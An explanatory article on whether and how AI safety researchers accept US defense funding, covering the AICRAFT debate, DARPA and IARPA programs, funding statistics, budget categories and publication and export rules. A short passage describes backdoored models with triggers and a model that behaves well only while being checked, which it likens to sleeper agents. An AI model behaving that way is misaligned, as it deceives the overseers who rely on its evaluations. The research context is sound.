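# Accepting military research funding for AI safety and robustness work

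## Who funds AI safety research for defense, and why it is disputed

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems reliable, controllable and free of hidden faults. In the United States, defense and intelligence agencies fund much of the academic work on these problems. The main funders are the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) and the research offices of the Army, Navy and Air Force. These agencies want AI that soldiers and analysts can depend on. Many civilian researchers want the same properties for other reasons, but disagree about whether to accept the agencies' money.

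A small DARPA-funded offer made that disagreement public in March 2026. AE Studio, a Los Angeles company of about 150 people that builds AI systems for clients and also does safety research, posted a call for applications on LessWrong, an online forum popular with alignment researchers (people who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). The company offered in the announcement, *AICRAFT*, to assign a team of its engineers to each of six researchers' untested ideas for a two-week pilot. Each researcher would write a 500-word abstract, spend about two hours a week steering the work, and receive $1,000 and a final report. AE Studio would provide at least 60 hours of engineering and recommend the best pilots to DARPA for another three months.

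The company argued that alignment specialists have more ideas than time to test them, while the country has plenty of ordinary machine-learning engineers. It also argued that the needs of the Department of Defense (DoD) should advance alignment research, because a military cannot field a system that pursues hidden objectives or changes its behavior when conditions shift. Successful pilots, it said, would strengthen the case for government funding on a scale that philanthropy cannot match. The stipends totaled $6,000, and the dispute was over where the effort might lead.

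### The argument under the announcement

One reader, who called themself strongly anti-war, objected that such a post had no place on a safety forum. The reader considered militaries about the worst actors for misusing AI and compared the post to a petrochemical company recruiting at an environmental conference. They argued that a system aligned to a military does what that military wants, so if the military means to do harm, better alignment makes the system better at harm. They concluded that AI would also need firm moral principles, such as peace and lawful behavior. They added that US actions in Iran and Venezuela at the time broke international law, and that AE Studio should have acknowledged the moral problem.

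Mike Vaiana of AE Studio replied with some sympathy. He had once refused to take part in an experiment on a living fly's brain because he couldn't be sure the fly wasn't suffering. But he wrote that AICRAFT, unlike the applied work DARPA also funds, was "6.1" research, the DoD budget category for basic science. He likened this funding to grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency that supports much of US university science. He argued that someone could share all of the objector's values and still have no reason to stop the project, unless they wanted to stop basic alignment research altogether.

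This addresses concerns about the content of the research better than concerns about the customer. The objector had asked what a military wants alignment for, and AE Studio's own pitch emphasized military deployment. When Vaiana shared a DARPA letter about a larger program that June, he called the program a crucial step toward getting alignment research into government and military applications. Basic research done with that hope may well be worth doing, but the 6.1 label doesn't settle whether to help the military use it.

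In another reply, a commenter challenged the objector's reasoning, arguing that DoD will build AI systems whether or not alignment researchers help, so a boycott leaves the work to fewer, less capable people and the systems end up worse aligned. The commenter accused the objector of keeping a clear conscience while leaving everyone else worse off, and called moral principles for AI "a wish" rather than a technical proposal. The commenter thought the research should be judged only by whether it makes a catastrophe from advanced AI less likely. The argument depends on DoD going ahead without these researchers, but the commenter gave no evidence that it would.

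The two commenters also seem to have been worried about different dangers. The objector feared a weapon that obeys its operator, while the reply was mostly about systems that don't. Making a model follow its operator's intentions reduces the second danger but leaves the first unchanged or makes it worse. This is probably their main point of disagreement, and neither of them quite addressed it.

Readers also asked who would judge the proposals, who would decide whether the project grew, and how those people understood the alignment problem. Vaiana answered that AE Studio would do the judging and wanted ideas with high potential that would otherwise go untested, but he hesitated to be more concrete. Another reader asked whether the researcher, AE Studio or the US government would own the results, and what might prevent their publication. Nobody answered in the thread. The question matters because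 the valuable output of a project like this is often code or a dataset, and AE Studio had promised only a report. By contrast, the call for the *AIAF Fellowship 2026* (2026), which AE Studio runs with the AI Alignment Foundation, lists a public forum post as an output, along with a paper when the research supports one.

There is little public information about the pilots themselves. In May 2026 AE Studio still listed AICRAFT among its active research, but neither that list nor its page about alignment work names the six researchers, gives a result or mentions an extension. Vaiana has advertised a further round of six two-week sprints with government money, this time for researchers who will work on one of six questions that AE Studio has chosen.

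### The agencies and the people they pay

The United States created DARPA in 1958 in response to the first Soviet satellite. DARPA hires program managers for a few years at a time, and each runs programs with fixed end dates. It has no laboratories of its own, so it pays outside teams to do the research. IARPA copies this model for the intelligence agencies. It answers to the Director of National Intelligence and is not part of DoD, though its research calls look much like DARPA's.

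The Army Research Office (ARO), the Office of Naval Research (ONR) and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR) mostly support basic science at universities, often through grants to a single professor or a small group. Their program officers may follow one field for many years. The military services also have laboratories that do their own research, such as the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). These laboratories sometimes manage awards for DARPA, so the agency named on an award isn't always the one funding it.

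Some arrangements involve the military in research much more directly than a grant does. The MIT AI Accelerator, a partnership between the university and the Air Force, has started more than 20 projects since 2019, involving more than 150 faculty, researchers and students. Every project team includes Air Force personnel, who also connect the team with interested parts of DoD.

The word for whoever does the research in a DARPA or IARPA program is "performer". A performer may be a university, a company or a laboratory, and the legal form of the payment affects what it owes:

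- A *grant* supports work that serves a public purpose. The agency doesn't expect to take much part in it, and the recipient mainly owes an honest effort and regular reports.
- A *contract* is a purchase. The agency is buying research for its own use, and the contractor owes it specified deliverables.
- A *subcontract* is an agreement in which the holder of the main contract, the prime contractor, pays someone else to do part of the work. The prime passes on many of the government's terms and can add its own.

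US agencies also use hybrids such as the cooperative agreement, a grant in which the agency expects to be closely involved. These distinctions matter to individual researchers. In AICRAFT, DARPA paid AE Studio, and a university researcher could join only through a subcontractor agreement with AE Studio. The researcher would have had to settle ownership and publication with the company, under terms it had agreed with DARPA.

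### From solicitation to final test

A DARPA program usually begins with a program manager who must persuade the agency to fund work on a particular problem. Sometimes the agency first funds a small "seedling" project, such as AICRAFT, to find out whether the idea deserves a full program. It may also publish a nonbinding request for information. The agency then publishes a solicitation describing the research it wants and the terms it offers. Teams submit short abstracts, then full proposals. Reviewers score them, and the agency negotiates awards with the winners.

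AI Forge, a much bigger offer than AICRAFT, took its early steps publicly in 2026. DARPA developed it with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian office in the federal standards agency, so a professor who sees NSF as the alternative to defense money may find NSF and DARPA on the same program. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the program is needed because companies neglect many AI problems that matter for national security but have no immediate commercial use, and they neglect them for that reason. The program's report on research challenges (DARPA, 2026) also describes access for university researchers to computing power and models on the scale that the leading companies use, which is another draw.

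The program manager, Matthew Marge, set out the steps in a letter to universities, *Announcing the Next Phase of AI Forge* (2026). Eight leading AI companies and more than fifteen chief AI officers from DoD and the intelligence agencies had helped draw up the list of challenges. Each university could send one response by June 22, with the approval of its provost or vice president for research. A call for abstracts and a "pitch day" would follow. Projects would cover interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), control and robustness, last up to a year, and receive from $750,000 to $3 million or more. *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*, a summary by the consultancy EverGlade, reports that DARPA expects participants to share intellectual property with one another, preferably under open-source licenses, which addresses the question that went unanswered under the AICRAFT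 post. By late August, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the website that hosts the program's forum, listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

After the awards are made, a typical program assigns the funded teams to "technical areas" and divides the work into phases. Each phase has numerical targets, and a team that misses them may lose its funding. Often a separate team with no stake in the result runs the tests. The last phase ends in a demonstration, after which one of the armed services or a company may or may not take over the technology.

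DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program (ACE), which set out to have AI fly fighter jets in close combat, shows the later stages. Dynetics won a contract for one phase of one technical area, an AI system for managing air battles. Shephard Media's *DARPA selects Dynetics for ACE programme* put the value at $2.6 million over 16 months. A University of Iowa laboratory also worked on the program. Air Force test pilots flew there in jet trainers with cockpit sensors that recorded their bodily responses, and researchers checked the readings for signs of whether a pilot trusted the AI (DARPA, 2023). In July 2026 DARPA (2026) reported that an AI agent had controlled a modified Air Force F-16 in flight, with a human supervising. The aircraft belongs to a joint effort that began under ACE, and DARPA presented the flight as progress toward developing combat AI quickly across the armed forces.

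The ACE combat program included a standard safety question, when to trust an automated system. ACE's combat purpose was public from the start. Programs whose solicitations never mention a weapon are harder cases.

### Why militaries and safety researchers want the same things

*Robustness* is how well an AI system keeps working when its inputs are unusual or when someone has chosen them to make it fail. For an image classifier, researchers often use an exact version. Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to an image x. The classifier is robust at x, up to a size ε, if

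f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Under this definition, a model is robust if no change to its input smaller than ε changes its answer. Early image classifiers failed this test badly, since changes too small for a person to notice could turn a correct label into a wrong one. The definition is narrow because it covers only small changes and doesn't require the original label to be right. Robustness in the broader sense also covers fog, damaged sensors and, for language models, prompts that circumvent safety training.

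DARPA's GARD program worked for years on the problem of inputs that make AI models fail. Militaries care about this problem because their opponents will look for such inputs, and safety researchers care because a model that behaves well only on familiar inputs can't be relied on with unfamiliar ones.

A *backdoor*, or trojan, is hidden behavior that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a backdoored classifier of road signs might give the same labels as a clean one on ordinary images, but when a sign has a small yellow sticker on it, give whatever label the attacker chose, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. Ordinary testing won't find this, because the test images have no stickers. Finding it requires searching the model for an unknown trigger, which is the task IARPA set in its TrojAI program.

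Defense agencies worry about backdoors because they use models and training data from sources they can't fully inspect. Alignment researchers see a similar problem in a model that behaves well while people are checking it and differently afterwards. From the outside, it would look much like a model with a backdoor triggered by the end of the checking. AE Studio has DARPA funding for work under the name "Sleeper Agents" on finding and removing hidden deceptive behavior in language models.

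Reliability is the least disputed overlap between military and civilian interests. Stanford researchers have flight-tested AI assistants for pilots with the Air Force Test Pilot School. In a Stanford news article (Beach, 2026), one of the researchers, Mykel Kochenderfer, describes the aim of making flying safer for everyone. An assistant that gives a military pilot sound advice could presumably do the same for an airline pilot.

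The overlap has limits, though, which are visible in AI Forge's second list of challenges, published by GovSignals. Some entries resemble topics in alignment research, such as controlling AI that carries out research on its own or checking scientific results from systems that exceed human expertise. Another is about preserving "mission integrity" against adversaries who adapt. The mathematics of robustness doesn't depend on what a system is for, so a targeting system that nobody can fool also counts as robust.

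### The positions, and the order of the decision

People who accept defense money believe that safer AI is worth having whoever pays for it, and that the good the research will do outweighs concerns about the funder's other activities. Others accept it only on conditions, such as freedom to publish, no classified work, or limits on the kind of project. Those who refuse believe that the work strengthens an institution they should not help, or that taking the money makes them partly responsible for how the funder uses the results.

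Someone offered defense funding can first find out how much of the field's money comes from defense, what the award's budget category and conditions allow, and whether the work would run through a research center with classified projects. The next things to examine are the record of earlier programs and the funder's control over the direction of the research. Without those answers, it is hard to say much about what declining would change, who is responsible for later use in weapons, or whether corporate or philanthropic money would raise fewer ethical concerns. Institutions faced the question of military funding before AI. American universities and Congress dealt with it during the Vietnam War, physicists and computer scientists did so over missile defense in the 1980s, and German universities have addressed it in their statutes. Campus protests have raised it again since 2024.

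## Measuring the defense share of academic AI funding

In fiscal 2024, DoD paid for about 44% of the federally funded research in computer and information sciences at US universities, and about 29% of all university research in that field. These figures cover the whole discipline, including databases, networks and theory as well as AI. No comparable figure exists for AI safety research. Any figure quoted for it is probably the one for computer science, which could be too high or too low for AI safety.

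The percentages come from the Higher Education Research and Development Survey (HERD), which NSF's statistics office, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), runs every year. NCSES (2025) describes the survey as a census of colleges and universities that spend at least $150,000 a year on research and development. Each institution reports this spending by field and source of funds. Participation is voluntary, and NCSES estimates some of the missing amounts.

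### The basic calculation

For fiscal 2024, NCSES's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures* lists $1,150.8 million of DoD money in computer and information sciences, out of $2,597.4 million from all federal agencies. Spending in the field from every source, according to NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures, by FY 2023 total, source of funds*, was $3,956 million. So the two shares are:

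1,150.8 / 2,597.4 = 44.3% of federal funding

1,150.8 / 3,956 = 29.1% of all funding

Most of the difference is $857 million that universities spent from their own funds. Someone looking for an outside grant may want to leave that money out, and DoD's share of the remaining funding is about 37%.

NSF is the next largest federal funder of computer science, with $910.3 million, or 35% of the federal money. Computer science depends on DoD much more than most fields do. Across all fields, DoD supplies 16% of federal research money at universities, while the health department supplies 55%.

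According to NCSES, DoD's spending on university research roughly doubled from $4.9 billion in fiscal 2014 to $10.2 billion in fiscal 2024, before adjusting for inflation. Only 11% of that went to computer and information sciences. DoD's share of federal money in the field fell from 45.0% to 44.3% in the last year because other agencies' spending grew faster.

NCSES released the fiscal 2025 edition in late November 2026, and the same division will work on its field tables. Early reports from individual universities suggest that defense money is still growing. UT News' *UT Holds No. 1 Ranking for Research Funded by National Science Foundation* (2026) reports $393 million of DoD-funded research at the University of Texas at Austin in fiscal 2025, up from $249 million the year before. The university is also developing semiconductor systems for DoD on a large scale, which could account for much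 of the increase, so these figures don't establish that AI funding jumped.

### Where the field's boundaries fall

HERD has no category for AI, and universities differ in what they classify as computer science. For fiscal 2024, the University of California, Berkeley reported only $19,000 of DoD money in computer and information sciences, and the University of Michigan reported $43,000. Both universities have large AI groups, but they house computer science with electrical engineering, so most of the relevant work probably appears under engineering, where Berkeley reported $31.9 million of DoD money and Michigan $63.6 million.

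The national figure also depends on which university department reports the work. DoD pays for 60% of federally funded university research in electrical, electronic and communications engineering. Adding that field to computer science raises DoD's share of the federal money from 44% to 53%. The combined figure isn't a better estimate for AI, because it includes a lot of radar and circuit design.

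The defense figure also omits some intelligence funding. IARPA isn't part of DoD, so its awards belong under "other" agencies, which together supplied $197.5 million in computer and information sciences. If all of that came from intelligence agencies, defense and intelligence together would account for 52% of federal money. The true share is surely lower, because that category also includes civilian agencies.

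### Counting Johns Hopkins with its laboratory

Five universities (Johns Hopkins, Georgia Tech, Southern California, Penn State and Carnegie Mellon) spent more than half of DoD's computer science money in fiscal 2024. Johns Hopkins alone spent $227.8 million, according to the breakdown by institution in NCSES's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*, while Stanford spent $5.7 million.

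The Hopkins total is so high because it includes the Applied Physics Laboratory, a university-affiliated research center (UARC), which is a laboratory that a university runs under a long-term DoD contract. Duraisamy (2026), in *Research Funding @ US Universities*, uses Hopkins as an example of totals that include money that "doesn't quite go to the university". Funding totals don't treat university-run laboratories consistently. The Cornell Review's *Research Continues to Build Cornell's Stature* notes that Hopkins's total includes the laboratory's $2.3 billion research budget, while MIT's excludes Lincoln Laboratory. Lincoln is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a government-funded laboratory that an outside organization runs, and NCSES surveys FFRDCs separately.

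A professor in an ordinary computer science department may therefore want the share without Hopkins. For fiscal 2023, NCSES's *Total and federally financed higher education R&D expenditures* gives Hopkins $299.5 million of federal money in the field. Of that, $229.0 million came from DoD, according to NCSES's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures, financed by the Department of Defense*. Subtracting Hopkins from both parts of the fraction gives:

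(1,089.2 − 229.0) / (2,417.9 − 299.5) = 40.6%

Georgia Tech also runs a large defense laboratory, so the table below shows the effect of removing it as well.

| Computer and information sciences, fiscal 2023 | DoD share of federal funding | DoD share of all funding |
|---|---|---|
| All universities | 45.0% | 30.1% |
| Without Johns Hopkins | 40.6% | 26.0% |
| Without Johns Hopkins and Georgia Tech | 37.2% | 23.4% |

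These subtractions remove slightly too much, because they exclude the two universities' ordinary departments along with the laboratories. NCSES also partly estimated the Hopkins figure for spending from all sources. Even so, DoD remains a very large funder of campus computer science when its two biggest recipients are excluded.

A broader measure of defense research at universities could include federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). DoD paid for $7.1 billion of research and development at these centers in fiscal 2025, according to NCSES's *Federally financed R&D expenditures from federal agencies*. But universities don't run all of them, and the total covers every subject.

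### Tracing subcontracts to their source

Suppose DARPA pays a company $2 million for research on robustness, and the company pays a university $500,000 to do part of it. The National Science Foundation's *Higher Education Research and Development Survey* instructs universities to report the original source of funds when they can. A university that follows this instruction reports the $500,000 as Department of Defense funding. If its accountants know only about the company, they will probably report the money as business funding.

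Businesses supplied $188 million of university spending in computer and information sciences in fiscal 2024. Even if all of it were defense money passing through companies, DoD's share of all funding would rise only from 29% to 34%. Most of it presumably isn't, so the undercount is likely to be much smaller.

Subcontracts between universities can lead to double counting. If one university receives $1 million from DARPA and passes $400,000 to another, both may report spending the $400,000, and the national total then includes it twice.

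NCSES also surveys federal agencies about their obligations, the amounts they commit to pay. These figures avoid some of these difficulties but add others. The survey covers every federal agency with research programs except the CIA and the National Security Agency. Agencies mostly know only whom they paid directly, so in the DARPA example they would record $2 million for a company and nothing for the university.

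That is probably one reason the two surveys differ so much. Site Selection's *Johns Hopkins tops list again* reports that DoD obligated $5.8 billion to universities in fiscal 2023, or 11.8% of federal support. HERD reports that universities spent $9.0 billion of DoD money that year, or about 15% of their federal funds. Timing must also play some part, because a university may spend an award over several years after the agency commits the money.

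The obligations data have the clear advantage of separating the armed services. For computer and information sciences in fiscal 2024, NCSES's *Federal obligations for applied research performed at higher education institutions* shows $29.9 million from the Navy, $24.8 million from the Army and $0.5 million from the Air Force.

The Air Force number is hard to believe, given that the service backs the MIT AI Accelerator. NCSES's *Preliminary federal obligations for research, by agency and field of R&D*, which covers companies and government laboratories as well as universities, shows the Air Force assigning $12 million of its $3.4 billion in fiscal 2025 research to computer and information sciences, $2.4 billion to engineering, and nearly $1 billion to "other fields". The Army, with less than half the research budget, reports $228 million in computer and information sciences. The Air Force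 seems to be classifying its AI research under other categories, so HERD, where universities choose the category, is a safer source for the defense share by field.

### Carnegie Mellon's 42%

Carnegie Mellon University, which has one of the country's largest computer science schools, gets 42% of its research funding from DoD, according to *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024), a critical study of DoD's research solicitations. The paper cites a 2023 figure from the university itself.

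HERD gives a lower share. Carnegie Mellon spent $107.2 million of DoD money in fiscal 2024, which ranked it 15th in the country. Its federal research spending the year before was $280.0 million, according to NCSES's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures, ranked by all federal R&D expenditures*. Dividing the 2024 DoD figure by the 2023 federal figure gives DoD roughly 38% of the federal money. DoD's share of all the university's research must be smaller, because companies, foundations and the university itself also fund research. Carnegie Mellon University's *Frequently asked questions* puts the federal part at more than half. If that covers the same spending as HERD, DoD's overall share is between 19% and 38%.

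The missing funding probably went to the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research and development center that Carnegie Mellon runs for DoD. HERD excludes the institute, but Higher Ed Dive describes it as one of the university's biggest recipients of federal research funding. In June 2025 the Air Force awarded Carnegie Mellon a contract worth up to $1.5 billion to continue defense research and development (Smith, 2025). The 42% figure is quite plausible if the institute is included.

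For someone joining Carnegie Mellon's computer science school, a comparison within the field is more useful. The university spent $60.2 million of DoD money on computer and information sciences in fiscal 2024, about 44% of the $136.8 million in federal money it spent on the field in fiscal 2023. That is almost exactly the national share, so by this measure its computer scientists depend on DoD about as much as those elsewhere, though they spend far more DoD money.

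### Award records and acknowledgments

Public databases list individual federal contracts and grants. PublicSource, a Pittsburgh news organization, used federal data to total DoD's commitments to selective private research universities since fiscal 2008. It found more than $2.8 billion for Carnegie Mellon, about $15.5 billion for Johns Hopkins and about $18 billion for MIT. The HERD survey reports only $135 million of DoD-funded research at MIT in fiscal 2024, so Lincoln Laboratory must account for most of the $18 billion.

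Widder and colleagues also describe Carnegie Mellon as third among all universities in DoD funding. This is hard to reconcile with HERD data, in which Georgia Tech, a public university, spent $922 million of DoD money in fiscal 2024. PublicSource compares Carnegie Mellon only with other selective private universities, which is safer.

Award records are better for investigating a particular grant than for estimating a national share. They show the agency, the recipient and the amount, but someone has to read the descriptions to decide which awards are for AI, and many are too vague to tell. Subcontracts are also easy to miss. A researcher in AICRAFT, for instance, would have worked under DARPA's award to AE Studio, so a search for direct awards to the researcher's university wouldn't have found the project.

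Solicitations are even less suitable for measuring funding. Widder and colleagues collected 7,187 DoD documents from 2007 to 2023, which can help show what the agencies wanted from researchers but not how much they spent or on whom.

Counting the funders named in papers' acknowledgments links funding to research most directly. An acknowledgment can connect a particular result to a DARPA program even when the money came through a company. But acknowledgments rarely give an amount, so a small grant that paid for a student's summer looks the same as one that paid for the whole project.

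The defense share of papers, which is not the same as its share of spending, also depends on how papers with several funders are counted. If four of ten papers acknowledge DARPA, and three of those four also acknowledge NSF, then DARPA supported 40% of the papers. If each paper's credit is divided equally among its funders, DARPA's share is 25%.

No published count of this kind seems to give a defense share for AI safety papers, and there is no standard figure for machine learning as a whole either. Anyone counting AI safety papers would first have to decide which ones qualify. Including work on adversarial inputs and backdoors would add a lot of research funded by DARPA's GARD and IARPA's TrojAI programs. A list limited to the alignment of language models would probably contain more work by AI companies and nonprofits, much of which has no federal grant and doesn't appear in HERD. This choice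 could easily change the measured share more than any of the accounting problems above.

The question is much easier to answer for one laboratory. A prospective student or collaborator can check the acknowledgments in its papers from the past few years for any grant or contract numbers, then look them up in the award records. These records often show which agency paid, how much it committed and whether another organization held the main award.

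## Reading the budget category and the conditions of an award

Two researchers funded by the same defense agency for similar work can have very different freedom to publish it. The difference comes mainly from the budget category of the money, where they do the work, and a few clauses in the award. A researcher can find out all of this before signing, though often only by asking.

### What 6.1, 6.2 and 6.3 mean

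DoD (also called the Department of War since September 2025) sorts its research and development money into numbered budget activities. Academic researchers mostly deal with 6.1 (basic research), 6.2 (applied research) and 6.3 (advanced technology development). The research contracting rules in effect since February 2026, the Department of War's *Class Deviation*, cite DoD's Financial Management Regulation for the full definitions. A guide for officials who review proposals (Department of War, 2026) gives shorter definitions of basic and applied research, taken from an international handbook on research statistics. The examples below are hypothetical.

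- *6.1, basic research*, is theory or experiment whose main purpose is to learn more about "the underlying foundations of phenomena". In AI robustness, a 6.1 project might try to prove how much accuracy an image classifier must give up to withstand every change smaller than ε.
- *6.2, applied research*, also seeks new knowledge but is "directed primarily towards a specific practical aim or objective". A project might develop a defense for models that find vehicles in infrared images, and measure how often an attacker defeats it.
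- *6.3, advanced technology development*, covers building components or prototypes and testing them in the field or in a realistic simulation. A project might install the defended model on a surveillance drone and have a hostile team try to fool it at a test range.

All three projects could use the same mathematics. The budget category describes how close the work is to a product. Widder and colleagues argue that even calls for basic research serve military aims.

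The type of solicitation doesn't show the category either, because DoD can use a broad agency announcement, a common form of DARPA solicitation, for anything from 6.1 to 6.4, which covers more advanced prototypes. If the solicitation doesn't give the category, a researcher can ask the program manager which "program element", or budget line, funds the particular award, since a large program may draw on several. The program element's number begins with 0601 for basic research, 0602 for applied research and 0603 for advanced technology development.

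These categories don't help much with an IARPA award, because IARPA's money comes from the intelligence budget and the DoD policies that attach consequences to 6.1 and 6.2 are instructions to DoD's own departments and agencies. A presidential directive on fundamental research covers all federal agencies, but for anything more specific an applicant has to read IARPA's solicitation and the draft award. The applicant should also check which office will sign the award, since a DoD contracting office that handles it for IARPA may add DoD's clauses.

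### The 1985 directive and DoD's two memoranda

The policy that protects publication came out of a Cold War dispute over Soviet access to American technology. In 1982 DoD and NSF sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study of whether the government needed to control scientific information. The panel, chaired by Dale Corson of Cornell University, found that a significant amount of technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication contributed little to this.

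Three years later the Reagan administration issued NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". The definition excludes proprietary research, industrial development, design and production. If national security requires control over the results, the agency must classify them. Otherwise it may not restrict how researchers conduct or report the work, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

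The directive therefore does not allow an official to leave a project unclassified but insist on approving its papers. The exception for statutes is large, though, because export control laws can still apply.

Under Secretary of Defense John Young restated the policy for DoD in June 2008, and his successor, Ashton Carter, did so again in May 2010. The Department of Defense's *Fundamental Research* (2010), which is Carter's memorandum with Young's attached, connects the directive to the budget categories. DoD had also put the same definition into federal regulations, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 249.3 Definitions*. It works as follows:

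| Budget category | Where the work takes place | Status under the memoranda |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | University or company | Fundamental research |
| 6.2 | University campus | Fundamental research, with rare exceptions |
| 6.2 | Company, or off campus | Not automatically fundamental |
| 6.3 or higher | Anywhere | Not automatically fundamental, but officials may leave it unrestricted |

The exception for 6.2 work on campus has two conditions. The work must be highly likely to reveal either how well a military system performs or manufacturing technology that is unique and critical to defense, and the parties must have recorded the restrictions in the contract or grant. A study of how to fool the sensor on a particular missile might meet the first condition, but a general study of attacks on infrared classifiers probably wouldn't.

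Vaiana described the AICRAFT money as 6.1, so under this definition even AE Studio's own work would count as fundamental research. If the money had been 6.2, the company's work would not have qualified automatically, and a professor working under the company would have needed DoD to agree that the subcontracted part was fundamental.

Carter told officials to keep fundamental research awards free of export controls, publication restrictions and limits on foreign researchers, and to make exceptions only with high-level approval. Aftergood (2010), in *DoD Affirms Policy on Open Research*, found Carter's memorandum nearly identical to Young's and saw no evident reason for issuing it. But Carter added, usefully for universities, that the restrictions on a prime contract should not pass down to a subcontractor whose work DoD certifies as fundamental research.

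### The disclosure clause in contracts

The memoranda are instructions to DoD's officials, while a contractor has to follow the contract. DoD's standard disclosure clause, numbered 252.204-7000, starts from nearly the opposite position to NSDD-189. It prohibits the contractor from releasing any unclassified information about the contract, or a related program, to anyone outside its organization. The contractor escapes the prohibition only if:

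- the contracting officer, the official who signs and manages the contract, has approved the release in writing;
- the information is already public; or
- the information comes from a project that the contracting officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research.

The Department of Defense (DoD) added the exception for fundamental research in 2013. The notice announcing the change, *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2013), includes DoD's replies to public comments. One commenter wanted DoD to presume that all the research it funds is fundamental. DoD replied that this might be appropriate for grants, but that research under contracts is often applied or advanced and could produce "the seed for future defense technologies". Another commenter wanted to keep the clause out of university contracts for 6.1 and 6.2 work except in extremely rare cases. DoD left that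 decision to the contracting officer, who may omit the clause after judging that the information can be made public.

Under the memoranda, 6.1 research is fundamental because of how DoD funds it, but the clause requires the contractor to have a written determination. A professor with a 6.1 contract, the standard clause and no determination must therefore request permission at least 10 business days before releasing new results (DoD had first proposed 45). The clause sets no deadline for an answer, so the professor could easily lose a place at a conference while waiting.

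The version in the DFARS (2025), DoD's supplement to the federal contracting rules, adds a condition dating from 2016 that the project involve no "covered defense information", a category of sensitive but unclassified material. The clause remained in force in July 2026 under the Department of War's *Class Deviation* (2026), the revised rules on information security. Contracting officers must include it when a contractor will see or produce unclassified information that may be unsuitable for public release.

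Grants and cooperative agreements follow separate regulations, so this clause normally doesn't apply to them. That is a good reason for a university to request a grant, although the agency chooses the type of award. Research contracts also require the contractor to acknowledge DoD's support, which matters to anyone who doesn't want the department's name on a paper.

### Classification, export controls and sensitive information

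An agency can still classify fundamental research. NSDD-189 requires it to consider classification before making an award and to review awards periodically, so research could be classified after the award is signed. Universities that do classified research often keep it in separate laboratories off campus.

Export controls can affect a laboratory that never sends anything abroad. The two main sets of US rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which cover many technologies with both civilian and military uses, and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover military technology. Under both, giving controlled technical information to a foreign citizen in the United States can count as an export. A professor might therefore need a license before letting a foreign doctoral student work with that information.

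Both sets of rules generally exempt the results of fundamental research, but not a controlled sensor or restricted software that the sponsor lends to the project. A university can also lose the exemption by agreeing to let the sponsor veto publication, and that loss can restrict who may work in the laboratory. A short review to remove the sponsor's own confidential information usually doesn't affect the exemption.

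*Controlled unclassified information* (CUI) is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to limit how people handle or share. When such information must have these protections and is part of a DoD contract, it generally becomes covered defense information. The Department of War's definition includes material that the contractor collects or develops during the work, as well as material that the department supplies. Technical information, which includes data sets and source code, can qualify if it has a military use.

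Suppose a university team is testing a defense on public images, and the sponsor offers a better set of infrared images marked CUI. If the team accepts them, the project involves covered defense information and no longer meets the disclosure clause's condition for free publication. The team might do better to stay with public data or ask DoD to put the infrared tests in a separate project.

A contractor with covered information must also apply a federal cybersecurity standard, NIST SP 800-171, to the systems that hold it, and report cyber incidents within 72 hours of discovering them. In July 2026 DoD suspended the next phase of its program for certifying contractors' security, but it kept the underlying standard.

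### Terms passed down by a prime contractor

A university subcontracting to a company can face restrictions that DoD never intended for it. The disclosure clause requires the prime contractor to put a similar requirement in each subcontract, and the subcontractor must send requests to publish through the prime. When DoD asked for comments on a draft of the clause in 2011, several respondents wanted to keep the prime out of decisions about what counts as fundamental research. DoD refused in its 2013 reply because the government has no contract with the subcontractor. But it confirmed that once it finds part of the work to be fundamental research, the finding also applies to the subcontractor doing that part.

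Universities had complained about such terms for years. In 2008 two groups that represent research universities, the Association of American Universities and the Council on Governmental Relations, published a survey of 20 institutions on restrictive clauses. It found that DoD agencies and their contractors were adding limits on publication and on foreign researchers to awards for fundamental research (AAU, 2008). The situation hadn't improved since a survey of the same universities four years earlier, and agencies had extended the restrictions from contracts to grants and cooperative agreements.

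The two associations had an interest in this result, but the AAU says a 2007 National Academies report also found that restrictive language was increasing in DoD contracts. Young issued his 2008 memorandum partly in response to the universities' study. The survey predates Carter's memorandum and the 2013 change to the clause, so it can't show how common the problem is now. It does show that contracting staff don't always follow department policy, and that universities need to read grants as carefully as contracts.

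### Collaborators and co-authors under the 2026 rules

A researcher who is free to publish may still not be free to choose collaborators. *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*, from the Department of War, lists the main measures in DoD's January 7, 2026 memorandum on security in fundamental research. DoD will not give fundamental research assistance awards to companies on its "1260H list" of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. Its offices will share their risk reviews in one repository, conduct additional annual spot checks, and develop automated vetting and continuous monitoring where feasible. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes these steps as part of a wider tightening across the federal government.

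A decision matrix followed in March, in the same Department of War guide that defines basic and applied research. It applies to "covered individuals", the people essential to a project, such as its principal investigator. Officials compare these people's records with 13 government lists of foreign companies, institutions and individuals. The main outcomes are:

| What the officials find | Consequence |
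|---|---|
| A key researcher is taking part in a malign foreign talent recruitment program | DoD can't fund the project |
| The proposal includes research with a listed entity or its employees | DoD can't fund the project |
| In the past five years, a key researcher had a post with a listed entity, or funding from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea | DoD must require measures to reduce the risk |
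| In the past five years, a key researcher published with someone from a listed entity or a malign recruitment program | DoD must require measures to reduce the risk |
| A foreign collaboration has none of the matrix's risk factors | DoD requires no measures |

A malign recruitment program offers pay, research money or other rewards from a foreign source in return for conduct such as transferring intellectual property without permission or hiding the arrangement. A program can also qualify because of its sponsor, for example an entity based in China.

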